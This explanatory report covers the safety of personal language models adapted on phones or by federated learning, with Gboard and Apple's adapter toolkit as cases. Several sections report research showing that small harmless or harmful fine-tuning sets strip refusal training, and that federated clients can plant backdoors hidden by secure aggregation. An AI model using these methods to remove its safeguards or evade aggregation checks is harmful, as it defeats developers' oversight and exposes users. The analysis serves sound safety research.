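# Personal AI models trained on a user's device or by federated learning: what safety can be assured when the developer cannot see the weights

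## What developers can no longer check when training moves to the user's device

A personal AI model is a language model adapted to one person, usually by further training on that person's messages, documents or choices. The training can run in a company's data centre or on the person's own phone. If it runs on the phone, the private text need never leave the device. Federated learning trains a shared model for many people. Each phone computes a change to the model from its local data, and a server combines the changes without collecting the data. On-device training and federated learning both protect privacy by withholding information from the company that made the model, but people also expect that company to keep the model safe, and much of its safety work consists of inspecting the information that is withheld.

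Both on-device and federated training start from a base model, the general model that an organisation, the developer, trains, tests and ships before any personal adaptation. App makers are the companies that build products on that model, and the user is the person with the phone.

A model trained only to continue text will often help with a harmful request as readily as with a harmless one, so developers add refusal training. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method. The developer collects prompts that ask for something dangerous, pairs each with the response it wants (often a refusal) and trains the model on the pairs, either by imitation or with methods that learn from people's preferences between answers. Researchers measure the result as an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model complies with. A well-trained model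 scores close to zero.

### Adapters and reward updates

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and takes far more memory than running the model does. The cheaper and more common way is to freeze the base weights and train an adapter, a small set of added weights that changes how the base model behaves. Most adapters use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. For one weight matrix W, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, write it as

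W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

Here A has r rows and as many columns as W, B has as many rows as W and r columns, and α is a scaling factor. Training changes only A and B, and the adapter's size depends on r, its rank. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights. A rank-16 adapter for it has 16 × 4,096 weights in each of A and B, for a total of 131,072, or 0.8% of the original. But the product BA has the same shape as W, so the adapter can change all 16.8 million effective weights.

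The share can be even smaller across a whole model, because an adapter need not modify every matrix. In *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization*, Augenstein, Ding and colleagues (2026) used rank-4 adapters with 630,272 weights on Gemma 3 1B, a Google model with a billion weights, which is roughly the right size for a phone. A personal adapter is one made from a single user's data.

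Personalisation can also leave the language model alone and change the component that scores its answers. A reward model gives each answer a number for how much people would like it, and developers train it on pairs of answers of which somebody preferred one. A reward update fits this scoring to a single user. In the scheme that Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, introduced, all users share a few basic scoring functions, and each user has a short list of weights that sets how much each function counts. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, give user u's reward for answer y to prompt x as

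r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V w_u

where e(x, y) is a numerical summary of the prompt and answer, the columns of V are the shared scoring directions, and w_u holds the user's own weights, between one and 20 numbers in their tests. The user supplies comparisons. The model of choice behind the fit puts the probability that the user prefers one answer to another at σ(difference in reward), where σ is the logistic function, and fitting finds the w_u that makes the user's actual choices most likely. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) puts the number of comparisons needed, for a similar design, at a few dozen.

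*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes using a personal reward either as the target for later training or to choose among several answers the model has drafted. Safety is much easier to assure when the reward only chooses among drafts, because the tested weights don't change and a harmful answer can reach the user only if the existing model drafted it.

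The developer can also get some assurance from the mathematics. Bose and colleagues require each user's weights to be non-negative and sum to one. If every shared function scores a refusal above compliance for a given request, every possible user's reward does too, and the developer can check this without seeing anyone's weights. Eldagla and colleagues drop the restriction so that one user can reward what another penalises. With a single shared direction, 13 of their 1,000 user fits reversed the common preference.

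It is less clear how much such updates achieve. Eldagla and colleagues found no reliable gain from personal weights over shared ones on two real preference datasets, although their method did recover preferences they planted in synthetic data. They also report, from correspondence with the LoRe team, that a preprocessing bug affected LoRe's published accuracies.

### Harmless data can remove refusals

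An adapter changes the model's effective weights, which can easily damage its refusals even when the training data contains nothing objectionable. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available Meta model with eight billion weights, on 100 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. This raised the attack success rate from 6.2% to 75.4%.

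That was full fine-tuning. With a rank-32 LoRA adapter, the rate was 2.4% after 100 examples, slightly lower than at the start, and 44.8% after 5,000. Over the same training, the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 68.6% to 65.3%, so someone using it for ordinary tasks would have had little reason to suspect a problem. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model of similar size from Alibaba, was trained the same way, its rate rose only from 7.3% to 9.1%.

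On those figures, an adapter trained on a few hundred personal messages looks fairly safe, but Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Skin-Deep*, found the opposite with even smaller adapters, of rank 8. Qwen-2.5-7B complied with none of their 50 harmful prompts before training, 4% after training on five harmless Alpaca examples, and all of them after ten. Llama-3.1-8B reached 100% after five. It is hard to say what explains the gap between the two teams' results. They used different test prompts and judges, so their starting points differ (Llama begins at 30% in one paper and 6.2% in the other). Lee and colleagues also do not report the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that harmless LoRA training instead raised a three-billion-weight Llama model's refusal rate from 82%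 to 95%.

It is therefore safest to assume that a harmless adapter may leave refusals unchanged, improve them or remove them, and that the developer has to test the particular adapter to find out. Lee and colleagues tried to predict fragility from the base model alone, by measuring how its internal activations separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Of the five models that were safe to begin with, Gemma-2-9B had the lowest fragility score and also the lowest final compliance, at 68% after 200 examples against 100% for the other four. But Gemma had reached 100% at several smaller training sizes, and one model's final result is weak evidence that the score can predict fragility.

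Training on a user's personal data may weaken a model's safety even when the data is harmless. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared training on human-written answers with training on the model's own answers to the same questions, and found that the human-written answers did far more harm to safety. The content was harmless in both cases, but the human-written answers were newer to the model, and a user's own writing is new to it almost by definition. The tone of the training data also matters. In the experiments in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), training a model to sound warm led it to comply with harmful requests in a friendly voice, and a user might plausibly want a warm assistant.

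Guo and colleagues think so little training can undo refusals because the base model keeps its internal representation of what is harmful, while refusal training mostly builds a route from that representation to a refusal. The route sits late in the network, where small changes to the last layers can disrupt it. They tested this by copying the final-layer activations of a safety-trained model into its fine-tuned copy, prompt by prompt, which restored 96.9% of the lost margin between refusing and complying words. If they are right, repair should also take little training, and in their tests ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% after the 100-example runs. Somebody still has to notice that the model needs repair, and the timing of the check can matter. In a run that Wang and colleagues tracked on another model, Qwen3-8B, a safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 while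 the weights were changing fastest, then dropped below 1 later in training, so the model would have passed an early test.

### Three arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, the phone trains an adapter on the user's data. The data, the update and the finished weights all stay on the device, so the developer knows only the base model it shipped. Current language models are mostly not yet trained this way. Augenstein and colleagues, most of them at Google, call it computationally infeasible to train state-of-the-art phone models on phones. A high-end phone has 12 to 16 gigabytes of memory for everything it runs. The weights of one representative model take up 3.2 gigabytes even after compression, and training needs much more memory than running the model. Narrower systems are further along. According to *Does Personalization Break Trust?* (2026), systems that recognise household commands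 increasingly adapt on the device to one user's nicknames and shortcuts.

Federated learning divides things differently. At the start of a round the server sends the current shared model, the global model, to a group of clients, which may be phones or whole organisations. Each client trains on its local data and returns an update, the difference between the weights it received and the weights it ended with. The server adds a weighted average of the updates to the global model and begins again:

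new global model = old global model + Σ (nₖ/n) · Δₖ

where Δₖ is client k's update, nₖ the number of its training examples and n the total for the round.

In ordinary federated learning, the company can see the resulting model even though users' data stays on their phones. The server computes the global model and sends it out, so whoever runs the server can test it like any other model. The operator can also see each individual update, unless it adds secure aggregation, a protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates. Differential privacy, a separate measure, limits how much any one person's data can change the result. If a phone then privately trains its copy of the global model further, the developer cannot see the new weights, and its test of the global model no longer covers that copy.

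The remaining arrangement avoids training on the phone. Augenstein and colleagues built a hypernetwork, a network whose output is the weights of another network. The developer trains it once, off the device, and ships it. On the phone, it converts a few examples of the user's writing into a vector, and then converts the vector into the A and B matrices of a personal adapter. A phone can manage this because it takes only forward passes, the same kind of computation as answering a question. The user's examples and the generated adapter stay on the phone. The developer also has the hypernetwork and can test the adapters it generates for invented users, but these are only a sample of the possible adapters and don't include the one on any given phone.

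| Arrangement | Who sees the user's data | Who sees the individual update | Who sees the final weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adapter trained and kept on the phone | Phone only | Phone only | Phone only |
| Updates combined by a server | Phone only | Phone and server; with secure aggregation, phone only | Server and every phone that receives the global model |
| Adapter generated on the phone | Phone only | Phone only (the update is the generated adapter) | Phone only; the developer has the base model and the generator |

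### What access normally gives a developer

In an ordinary commercial service, by contrast, the customer uploads a file of examples, and the provider fine-tunes a model on it and hosts the result. Alssum and colleagues point out that the provider controls the safety training and the fine-tuning procedure but not the contents of the file. *SafeTuneBed* (2025) adds that providers do not repeat the expensive safety training afterwards, and so assume that the model will still refuse harmful requests. If that assumption is wrong, the provider can detect the problem or limit the damage by filtering the training data, testing the finished weights, monitoring the outputs and withdrawing a bad version.

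Developers cannot filter the training data in any of the three arrangements, because the user's data never reaches them. This matters less when the data is harmless, since, as Wang and colleagues note, such examples contain nothing toxic for a toxicity filter to catch. More elaborate selection helps somewhat. When Guo and colleagues used the 100 Alpaca examples that one ranking method rated least in conflict with safety, the attack success rate after full fine-tuning was 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for a random 100. Filtering is far more effective against openly harmful training data, so losing it matters more there.

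Losing the ability to test the finished weights is more serious, because an adapter's effect is hard to predict. A developer who has the weights can run the harmful test requests and measure the attack success rate. With federated learning, the developer can still do this for the global model, but not for adapters that stay on users' phones, whether the phone trained or generated them.

A hosted model runs on the provider's machines, where the provider can screen each request and reply and investigate when something looks wrong. A model that runs on a phone can answer without any message reaching the developer, even if it is an unmodified base model or a federated global model. A developer that tested the model thoroughly before release may therefore still learn nothing about its use.

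A developer that hosts a model can replace a bad version for everyone at once. If the model runs on phones, the developer can ship a new base model. This can also make old adapters less useful, because an adapter BA corrects one particular set of base weights W and generally has to be remade when W changes. But the phone has to install the new version first, and a user who prefers the old model and controls the device can keep a copy.

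### Three people

What these losses amount to depends on whom the developer is trying to guard against.

One kind of user wants an assistant that writes in their style and doesn't know that training it may have weakened its refusals. *Does Personalization Break Trust?* measured a milder, related problem. After a command recogniser learned a few personal commands through LoRA, it became worse at rejecting out-of-scope requests on all five benchmarks, while its accuracy on legitimate commands held. Part of the drop came from how the study scored confidence, but a smaller drop remained when the scoring method stayed the same before and after. Out-of-scope commands are not harmful requests, but the result shows how a user could remain unaware of the change, since the feature they use every day kept working while a safeguard they rarely trigger got worse. Such a user has no reason to resist a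 safety test or a repair that runs on the phone.

A user may also want to remove the model's refusals, and can do so by mixing harmful examples into the training data. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, training data with 5% explicitly harmful question-and-answer pairs produced attack success rates of 94% to 96% with standard LoRA. SaLoRA, a defence that steers the adapter away from safety-related directions in the weights, reduced this only to 84% on a Llama model and 88% on a Qwen model. The provider of a hosted service can at least choose whether to apply such a defence, but on a phone that choice may fall to the user who is trying to remove the refusals.

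The third person, the client whose update harms other users, exists only in federated learning. This client trains on whatever it likes and returns the result as an ordinary update, and the server then spreads the damage to users who did nothing unusual. The natural defence would be to inspect each update before combining it, but secure aggregation prevents the server from doing so. Testing the global model can expose a general loss of refusals, but it may well miss bad behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a phrase the attacker chose.

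## Gboard: federated learning in which the server sees only sums

Gboard is Google's keyboard app for phones. Small language models on the phone suggest the next word, complete phrases and rank possible corrections, and Google trains them on what people type. Google began using federated learning for this training with a proof of concept in 2017 and added formal differential privacy in 2022, according to Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024). Few federated systems have run for as long or at such a scale. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) puts Gboard's installations at about a billion.

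*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes models with between 2.4 and 6.4 million weights. These models only predict words, so they have no refusals for an attack to remove, and researchers have had to study such attacks in larger models. Gboard is useful here because it shows what a company can and can't check when it runs federated learning on real phones for years.

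### One training round

Google trains a separate model for each language and region. Xu and colleagues estimate that 13 million phones were available to train the next-word model for US English and 830,000 to train the one for European Portuguese.

A round begins when the server has found enough phones. A phone is eligible only while it is charging and on an unmetered connection, and Google has aimed for at least 6,500 phones a round. After taking part, a phone must wait two to six days, depending on the model, before it can do so again. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023), a Google white paper, says each phone also sends a token that helps the server reject botnets. The token contains no device identifier, and the server discards it, along with the phone's internet address, before combining any updates.

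The phones that contribute are far from a random sample. In *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) followed a Japanese model through 3,000 rounds over 38 days. Of the 35.5 million phones that were available at some point, 8.5 million contributed, 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received at least one task but never finished one.

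Each selected phone trains the current global model on locally stored text, a small batch at a time, and uploads its update. The server then adds the weighted average of the updates to the global model. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, write this step, with an added learning rate η that controls how far the model moves, as

w₍ₜ₊₁₎ = wₜ + η · (Σ nₖΔₖ) / (Σ nₖ)

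where wₜ is the global model at round t, and Δₖ and nₖ are phone k's update and number of examples, as before. Suppose η is 1, a phone with 100 examples raises one weight by 0.4, and a phone with 300 examples leaves it alone. The weight rises by 0.1. Training a model usually takes between 500 and 4,000 such rounds.

### Adding numbers without reading them

An update can reveal what a user typed even though it contains no text. In *Two Models are Better than One*, Suliman and Leith (2022) recovered typed words with high accuracy from updates to Gboard's next-word model and could often reconstruct the sentences. Training in small batches and adding noise on the phone did not prevent this. A server that can read individual updates may be able to read much of what people type.

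Secure aggregation removes that ability. Each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One phone adds the mask to its value and the other subtracts it. For example, phones A, B and C might hold the values 4, 7 and −2. A and B share a mask of 10, A and C share a mask of 3, and B and C share a mask of −5.

| Phone | Value it holds | Masks it applies | Number it sends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
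| A | 4 | +10 (with B), +3 (with C) | 17 |
| B | 7 | −10 (with A), −5 (with C) | −8 |
| C | −2 | −3 (with A), +5 (with B) | 0 |
| Sum | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The server receives 17, −8 and 0. None of these reveals the number a phone holds, but every mask appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the masks cancel and the total is still 9. A real update has millions of numbers, and the phone masks each one. The phone does the arithmetic modulo a large number, so values wrap around like hours on a clock, and a masked value on its own could come from any original value.

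Phones often lose their connection. If C disappears after the masks are fixed, the server has 17 and −8, which sum to 9 instead of the 11 that A and B hold between them, because the masks they shared with C are still in the total. The phones therefore give one another pieces of the secrets that generate the masks, so that if one phone drops out, the others can supply enough pieces for the server to remove the leftover masks.

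According to the white paper, the protection depends on the server and a sufficiently large number of phones following the protocol. If Google secretly ran phones A and B, it could subtract their combined 11 from the total of 9 and learn C's value, −2. In *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024), Daly, Eichner and colleagues, all at Google, call defending against a provider that inserts fake participants an open problem. According to Daly, Xiao and colleagues, device owners could, with substantial effort, inspect the software on their phones, but they had no way to verify what ran on the server.

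Google has also used secure aggregation less widely than the research literature might suggest. Of the more than twenty Gboard language models that Xu and colleagues describe, Google used it for only two, the next-word models for US English and for the Spanish of Spain, and it made training notably slower. For the rest, individual updates reached Google's server, which combined them immediately, kept no logs of them and gave nobody access to them. According to the white paper, Google gave priority to differential privacy because anyone can study a released model, while the server already had strict access controls. So for most of these models, only an internal rule, which Google could have changed, kept it from inspecting individual updates.

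### Clipping and noise

A sum can still give someone away. If only one person types a particular phrase, a model trained on the sum may learn to complete it. Differential privacy limits this in two steps, and the first is to clip each update:

Δ′ₖ = Δₖ · min(1, C/‖Δₖ‖)

Here ‖Δₖ‖ is the length of the update, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and C is the maximum length allowed. Xu and colleagues settled on a C of 5 for British English. With that limit, an update of length 20 would shrink to a quarter of its length, while one of length 3 would stay the same. The server also stops weighting phones by their number of examples, so a phone can't gain influence by training on more text.

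The second step is to add random noise to the sum. With m phones in the round, the new model is

w₍ₜ₊₁₎ = wₜ + (η/m) · (Σ Δ′ₖ + noise)

The noise added to each weight has a standard deviation of z × C. Gboard used a z of 7, so with C at 5 the standard deviation is 35, or about 0.005 after division by 6,500 phones. One phone can move the average by at most 5/6,500, which is less than 0.001, so the noise hides its contribution, while a pattern that thousands of phones share remains visible. Gboard's own algorithm, DP-FTRL, is a little more complicated. It correlates the noise in each round with the noise in earlier rounds so that some of it cancels over time, and its guarantee doesn't require the server to select phones at random.

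Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, give the standard definition of the guarantee. Let d and d′ be two datasets that differ only in one user's data, M the training procedure and E any set of possible results. Then

Pr[M(d) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(d′) ∈ E] + δ

A small ε (epsilon) means that one user's data barely changes the odds of any result, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. Google has published values for more than thirty Gboard language models. Daly, Eichner and colleagues give a range for ε of 0.994 to 13.69, with δ at one in ten billion. One phone's data can multiply the probability of a result by at most 2.7 under the strongest guarantee and by about 880,000 under the weakest, which is hardly a limit. These are worst cases, and actual leakage may be far smaller.

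Much of the difference comes from the number of phones, as some of the models in Xu and colleagues' results show. The last column uses zCDP, a related measure that is easier to add up over many rounds. A lower zCDP value also means more privacy.

| Next-word model | Estimated phones | Rounds | Most rounds any phone joined | zCDP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 16.6 million | 3,600 | 3 | 0.45 |
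| English (US) | 13 million | 2,800 | 7 | 1.31 |
| German | 3.24 million | 930 | 4 | 0.48 |
| Portuguese (Portugal) | 0.83 million | 530 | 8 | 1.86 |

In a small population, the same phones have to take part repeatedly, and each appearance reveals a little more. Google later trained the US English model with secure aggregation, and its zCDP fell to 0.25. That improvement came from scheduling rather than from the masks, because the new run needed only 1,360 rounds and a longer waiting time limited each phone to two of them.

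The guarantee covers one device in one training run, so someone who types on two phones has weaker protection. It doesn't count the privacy lost in tuning the training settings, and it holds only if the server actually adds the noise. Other published figures use different units. *Improving Gboard language models via private federated analytics* (Sun and Sun, 2024) reports an ε of 0.315 for a system that discovers new words, but that figure covers one word, and each user can contribute up to 60.

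### What Google can still do, and what it has given up

Google can check the global model, and replace it if necessary, without seeing any user's update. It can test the finished model, and authorised engineers can open the intermediate model after every round to see roughly when a problem began. Before a full release, Google compares the new model with the old one on live users. In Xu and colleagues' tests, German users picked the suggested word 8.28% more often with the federated model than with its predecessor. US English users picked it 0.39% less often with the federated model than with a model trained without differential privacy. If a release goes badly, Google can return to an earlier model.

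The server can't find out which phone caused a fault. Suppose that C, in the example above, has a corrupted update of 42 instead of −2. It sends 44, and the total is 53. The server may detect that 53 is implausibly high and discard the round, but it can't trace the fault from the numbers it received, 17, −8 and 44, because with other masks the largest could just as easily have come from A or B. In a Gboard round, the fault could have come from any of 6,500 or more phones. Google can still reject a phone that fails the integrity check or comes back too soon, but it can't exclude one for what its update contains.

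When a model is trained without secure aggregation, the server could in principle examine each update as it arrives. But the server then discards the updates and the network addresses, so nobody could trace a fault discovered weeks later to its source.

### Defences that need the hidden numbers

Most proposals for dealing with bad clients compare the updates with one another. The simplest replaces the average with the median. For the values 4, 7 and 42, the corrupted phone's 42 pulls the average up to 17.7, while the median is 7. Other methods drop the highest and lowest values for each weight, or discard whole updates that lie far from the rest. All of these methods need the individual values, but the server has only the masked numbers 17, −8 and 44, and their median, 17, gives it no information about the real values.

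*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) described this conflict. Secure aggregation was designed to compute sums, and most of these defences require other operations. Researchers had approximated one kind of median by running secure aggregation several times, but it was unclear which other methods could be adapted. *PRoVeFL* (2026) still describes schemes that both hide updates and resist bad clients as often resource-intensive, or dependent on weaker assumptions about whom to trust.

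Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, argue that Google loses little by giving up these defences, though this is open to dispute. Research on attacks often assumes that the attacker controls up to 25% of clients, which for Gboard would mean 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested more realistic shares and found that limiting the length of each update protected the model as well as more elaborate methods did. Some of the elaborate methods also made the model less accurate, because honest users differ and an unusual update may come from one of them. On an image-recognition task with 1,000 clients and no attack, plain averaging and averaging with a length limit both reached 86.6% accuracy, while Krum, which keeps only the update closest to its neighbours, reached 46.9%.

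But that study is most reassuring about attacks that Google is already well placed to detect. The attacks it examined were meant to make the model worse at everything, and Google's tests before release would probably catch a general loss of accuracy. Those tests are more likely to miss a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only on inputs the attacker has chosen.

### One bad phone and many

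Clipping and noise protect privacy, but they also limit what a bad client can do. Without clipping, which limits the length of each update, one client can send an update large enough to outweigh everybody else's. Sun and colleagues tested how well clipping and noise prevent backdoors in a model that reads handwritten digits. Each round had 30 clients, including one attacker. Most honest updates had a length below 2. A limit of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. A limit of 5 was too loose on its own, but adding a little noise helped to contain the attack. A single phone in Gboard is in a much weaker position than this attacker because it is one of at least 6,500 in a round and can join only a handful of rounds.

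Clipping worked less well for text than for images in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020). It cut the success rate of a backdoor in an image model from 90% to 26%. With the same limit on update length, three backdoors in a model trained on Reddit comments still worked 60% to 70% of the time, and adding light noise lowered two of them only to 57% and 55%. Gboard adds much more noise relative to one phone's update, so its models may well do better, but image results are a poor guide to how well clipping protects language models.

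Differential privacy also, by definition, limits how much a single bad client can raise the probability of a fault. If a given fault would appear with a probability of one in a million without that client, then at an ε of 4.49 the probability with the client is at most about 89 in a million. At an ε of 13.69, the limit is 88%.

The guarantee soon fails against several clients working together. Xie and colleagues give the general rule that for k clients, ε becomes kε and δ grows by a factor of (1 − e^(kε))/(1 − e^ε). With an ε of 4.49 and Google's δ, seven phones are enough to push the δ term above 1. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the bound then rules nothing out. The guarantee weakens more slowly when calculated in zCDP, but the privacy loss still grows with the square of the number of phones.

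Each additional malicious phone can shift the sum by up to C, while the noise stays the same size. Colluding phones can also all push in the same direction, whereas honest updates point in many directions and partly cancel. Sun and colleagues found that backdoors became much less effective when attackers made up less than 1% of clients. For a model trained on 13 million phones, 1% is 130,000 phones, which would be very hard to assemble. For European Portuguese, it is about 8,300. An argument for safety based on Gboard's billion installations is therefore much weaker for its smaller languages, which also have the weakest privacy guarantees.

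All of this assumes that bad clients clip their updates. In Gboard's algorithm the phone does the clipping, and under secure aggregation the server can't check the result. The limit still holds for someone who types misleading text into the genuine app, because the app clips every update regardless of the text. Someone who alters the app could skip the clipping, and would mainly have to get past Google's integrity check. Cryptographic proofs of an update's size could let the server check that each update is within the limit, and *Armadillo* (2025) goes further by making each client prove that it carried out every step correctly.

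### Google's case for a new definition

Gboard's method does not extend to the models that people now use as assistants. Daly, Eichner and colleagues put the practical limit for training across phones at about 10 to 20 million weights, because of the phones' memory, processing power and network connections. The billion-weight model that Augenstein and colleagues adapted for phones is at least 50 times larger. Adapters would raise the limit somewhat, but Daly, Eichner and colleagues think models with billions of weights would remain out of reach. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) describes another way Google has used private data, which combines federated learning with artificially generated text to improve both small and large models for Gboard.

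Daly, Eichner and colleagues propose a new definition of federated learning. The definition that researchers adopted in 2019 required each client's raw data to stay where it was. Theirs lets the data move, provided that clients keep full control over it, over which programs may use it and over how those programs anonymise their results. The new definition rests on four principles: users should be able to see and control how a company uses their data, each part of the system should receive as little information as possible, published results should reveal nothing unique to one person, and outsiders should be able to verify all of this.

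Under the new definition, data may leave the phone. Google now trains production Gboard models with a system, described by Daly, Xiao and colleagues, in which phones upload encrypted training data to enclaves, hardware-isolated areas of Google's servers that its own staff can't read. The move was meant to allow larger models, but the largest that Google had trained this way had only 10 million weights.

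All four principles concern what others can learn about users. None requires a way to find a faulty client or to test how the finished model behaves. The move to enclaves could still help find faulty clients, because a program inside an enclave can compare individual updates and reject suspicious ones without showing any of them to Google.

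## Adapters on phones: Apple's withdrawn toolkit and Google's adapter generator

Gboard's models only predict words, but iOS and Android now ship general language models that run on the phone. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann, 2026) points out that every user gets the same weights, so any personalisation comes from putting some of the user's data in the prompt. Personal adapters for these models exist only in research. The closest thing to reach ordinary phones was an Apple toolkit, now withdrawn, for adapters that belonged to an app rather than a person.

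### Apple's toolkit

In version 26 of its operating systems, released in 2025, Apple let app makers build on the language model that comes with the device. If the model wasn't good enough at a specialised task, the app maker could train a LoRA adapter to improve it. According to the toolkit's developer page, *Foundation Models adapter training*, this required a Mac with at least 32 gigabytes of memory or a Linux machine with a GPU. Apple suggested 100 to 1,000 examples for a basic task and 5,000 or more for a complex one. The app maker chose the examples and trained the adapter, and the user's phone only downloaded it.

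That made these adapters much easier to test than personal ones. The app maker had the finished weights before any user did, and one test covered everyone who downloaded them. Apple told app makers to evaluate their adapters for safety, and its training-data format included fields meant to improve safety. However, the page doesn't specify a test or a minimum score.

Apple kept control of the base model and of which apps could use adapters. An app maker could train an adapter and test it locally without permission, but to deploy it in an app, it needed an entitlement from Apple, which is a permission attached to its developer account. Each adapter worked with only one version of the base model, so an app maker might have to train several to support users on different system versions. An adapter took up about 160 megabytes, and Apple advised app makers to keep adapters on a server so that each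 phone could download only the one it needed.

Apple has now ended the scheme. According to the toolkit page, version 26.0.0 is the last release and doesn't work with version 27 of Apple's operating systems. An app maker that already used adapters asked in *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, whether an update was coming, and was told "we're no longer supporting adapters as of OS 27". Neither page gives a reason.

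Apple ended support for every app's adapters with a single operating system release, which took effect on each device that installed it. A developer could withdraw personal adapters in the same way without having seen them, as long as they depended on its operating system. Users who stayed on the old version would keep their adapters.

### Training an adapter on the phone

Geyko and colleagues trained adapters for SmolLM3-3B, a model with about three billion weights, on an iPhone 17 Pro. They saved memory by storing each frozen weight in four bits and training only a rank-8 adapter. They also discarded most of the intermediate results from the forward pass and recomputed them during the backward pass, which computes how to change the adapter. Augenstein and colleagues' view that phones can't train state-of-the-art models for phones now looks too pessimistic, at least for models of about this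 size.

Memory use peaked at 4.1 gigabytes with examples of up to 1,024 tokens, the words and word pieces that a model reads. The phone has 12 gigabytes, but iOS shuts down any app that uses more than about six gigabytes. A model with eight billion weights stayed below that limit only with examples of up to 256 tokens, which was too short for nearly all of the product reviews in the team's main test. The disagreement with Google is therefore partly about model size, since Augenstein and colleagues are considering models so large that a device barely has enough memory to run them, let alone train them.

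Training on one user's 405 product reviews took 1.74 hours and 47% of a battery charge. With 987 reviews, a fully charged phone ran out of power a little over halfway through. Heat cut the training speed by about half, and the app had to stay open with the screen on because iOS doesn't give background apps lasting access to the GPU. But these were some of the longest histories in the dataset. In a second test, in which the model tagged movies as a particular user would, the median user had 36 records and training took three minutes.

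The movie adapters raised accuracy from 36.6% to 48.6%, almost exactly as much as adapters trained on a server. Much of the gain went to the eight users with at least 100 records, who improved by 17 points on average. Groups with shorter histories improved by between zero and four points. On six other tasks, which the team tested only on a server, personal adapters made little difference.

In *MobileFineTuner*, Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) released open-source software that trains adapters on Android phones. When memory is short, the software moves the parts of the model not in use to storage. On a phone with 16 gigabytes of memory, training a half-billion-weight Qwen model on a set of science questions took 7.8 hours and used 2.9 gigabytes. Gemma 3 1B took 35.5 hours and used 8.9 gigabytes, more than twice the memory that Geyko and colleagues needed for a model three times its size.

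Geng and colleagues also tested the software with 28 students, who spent three months using a health assistant whose Qwen model trained on their phones at night. The app inserted each student's smartwatch records into question-and-answer templates, producing 8,000 training pairs per student. GPT-5.5, acting as judge, preferred the trained models' answers to the original model's in all five categories of question. Top marks required safe health suggestions, but that doesn't show whether the models would still refuse a harmful request. Geyko and colleagues didn't test refusals either. In Guo and colleagues' LoRA run, the model had lost much of its refusal training after 5,000 harmless examples. The models differ, but 8,000 pairs is enough to make a refusal test worthwhile.

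Both of these systems train only occasionally. *LOCAL* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps training while the user works. It runs on a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, so it is well beyond a phone for now. The seven-billion-weight model takes up 13.5 gigabytes, and total memory use peaked at between 21.6 and 23.5 gigabytes. If a request arrives during training, the system stops training at the next safe point and answers the user first. In one test, 95% of requests waited no more than 1.4 seconds, compared with 8.4 seconds for a system that suspended the model to train.

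LOCAL changes its weights so often that a safety test would go out of date almost immediately. In the same test it put 34 new adapter versions into use, and most of the team's runs had only 24 tasks. Each new version waits briefly before release while the old one keeps answering, and the system uses that time to prepare text it is likely to need. A safety test could run then too, though it would slow down the updates. Such a test would also be useful because a judge model scores each answer partly by how the user reacts to it, so if users complain about refusals, training may gradually discourage refusals. Liu and colleagues measured speed and memory and drew no conclusions about the quality of the model's answers.

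If a personal adapter turns out to be unsafe, the simplest repair is to delete it. In *Separable Expert Architecture*, Schneider, Schoenegger and Bariach (2026) keep everything the system has learned about a user, including a small LoRA adapter, in a bundle of 2 to 5 megabytes. They tested two models with four invented users. Without the bundle, the output was statistically close to that of the unpersonalised model in 82% of checks on one model and 89% on the other. They attribute the remaining cases to randomness in the generated text, which is plausible because the shared weights never changed. Deleting an adapter therefore restores a model that the developer has tested, but someone must first discover the problem, and the user must allow the deletion.

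### How Google's generator writes an adapter

In the experiments by Augenstein and colleagues, the hypernetwork that generates the adapter starts from eight examples of the user's writing, each paired with the request or summary it answers. The phone joins these into one long text and runs it through its existing language model, with a small extra adapter attached. It then averages the model's outputs into a single vector that represents the user.

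A set of small two-layer networks turns this vector into the personal adapter, with each network producing one A or B matrix. The first layer reduces the vector to 16 numbers and the second expands them into the full matrix. Augenstein and colleagues suggest thinking of the result as a blend of learned patterns, roughly

A = c₁P₁ + c₂P₂ + … + c₁₆P₁₆

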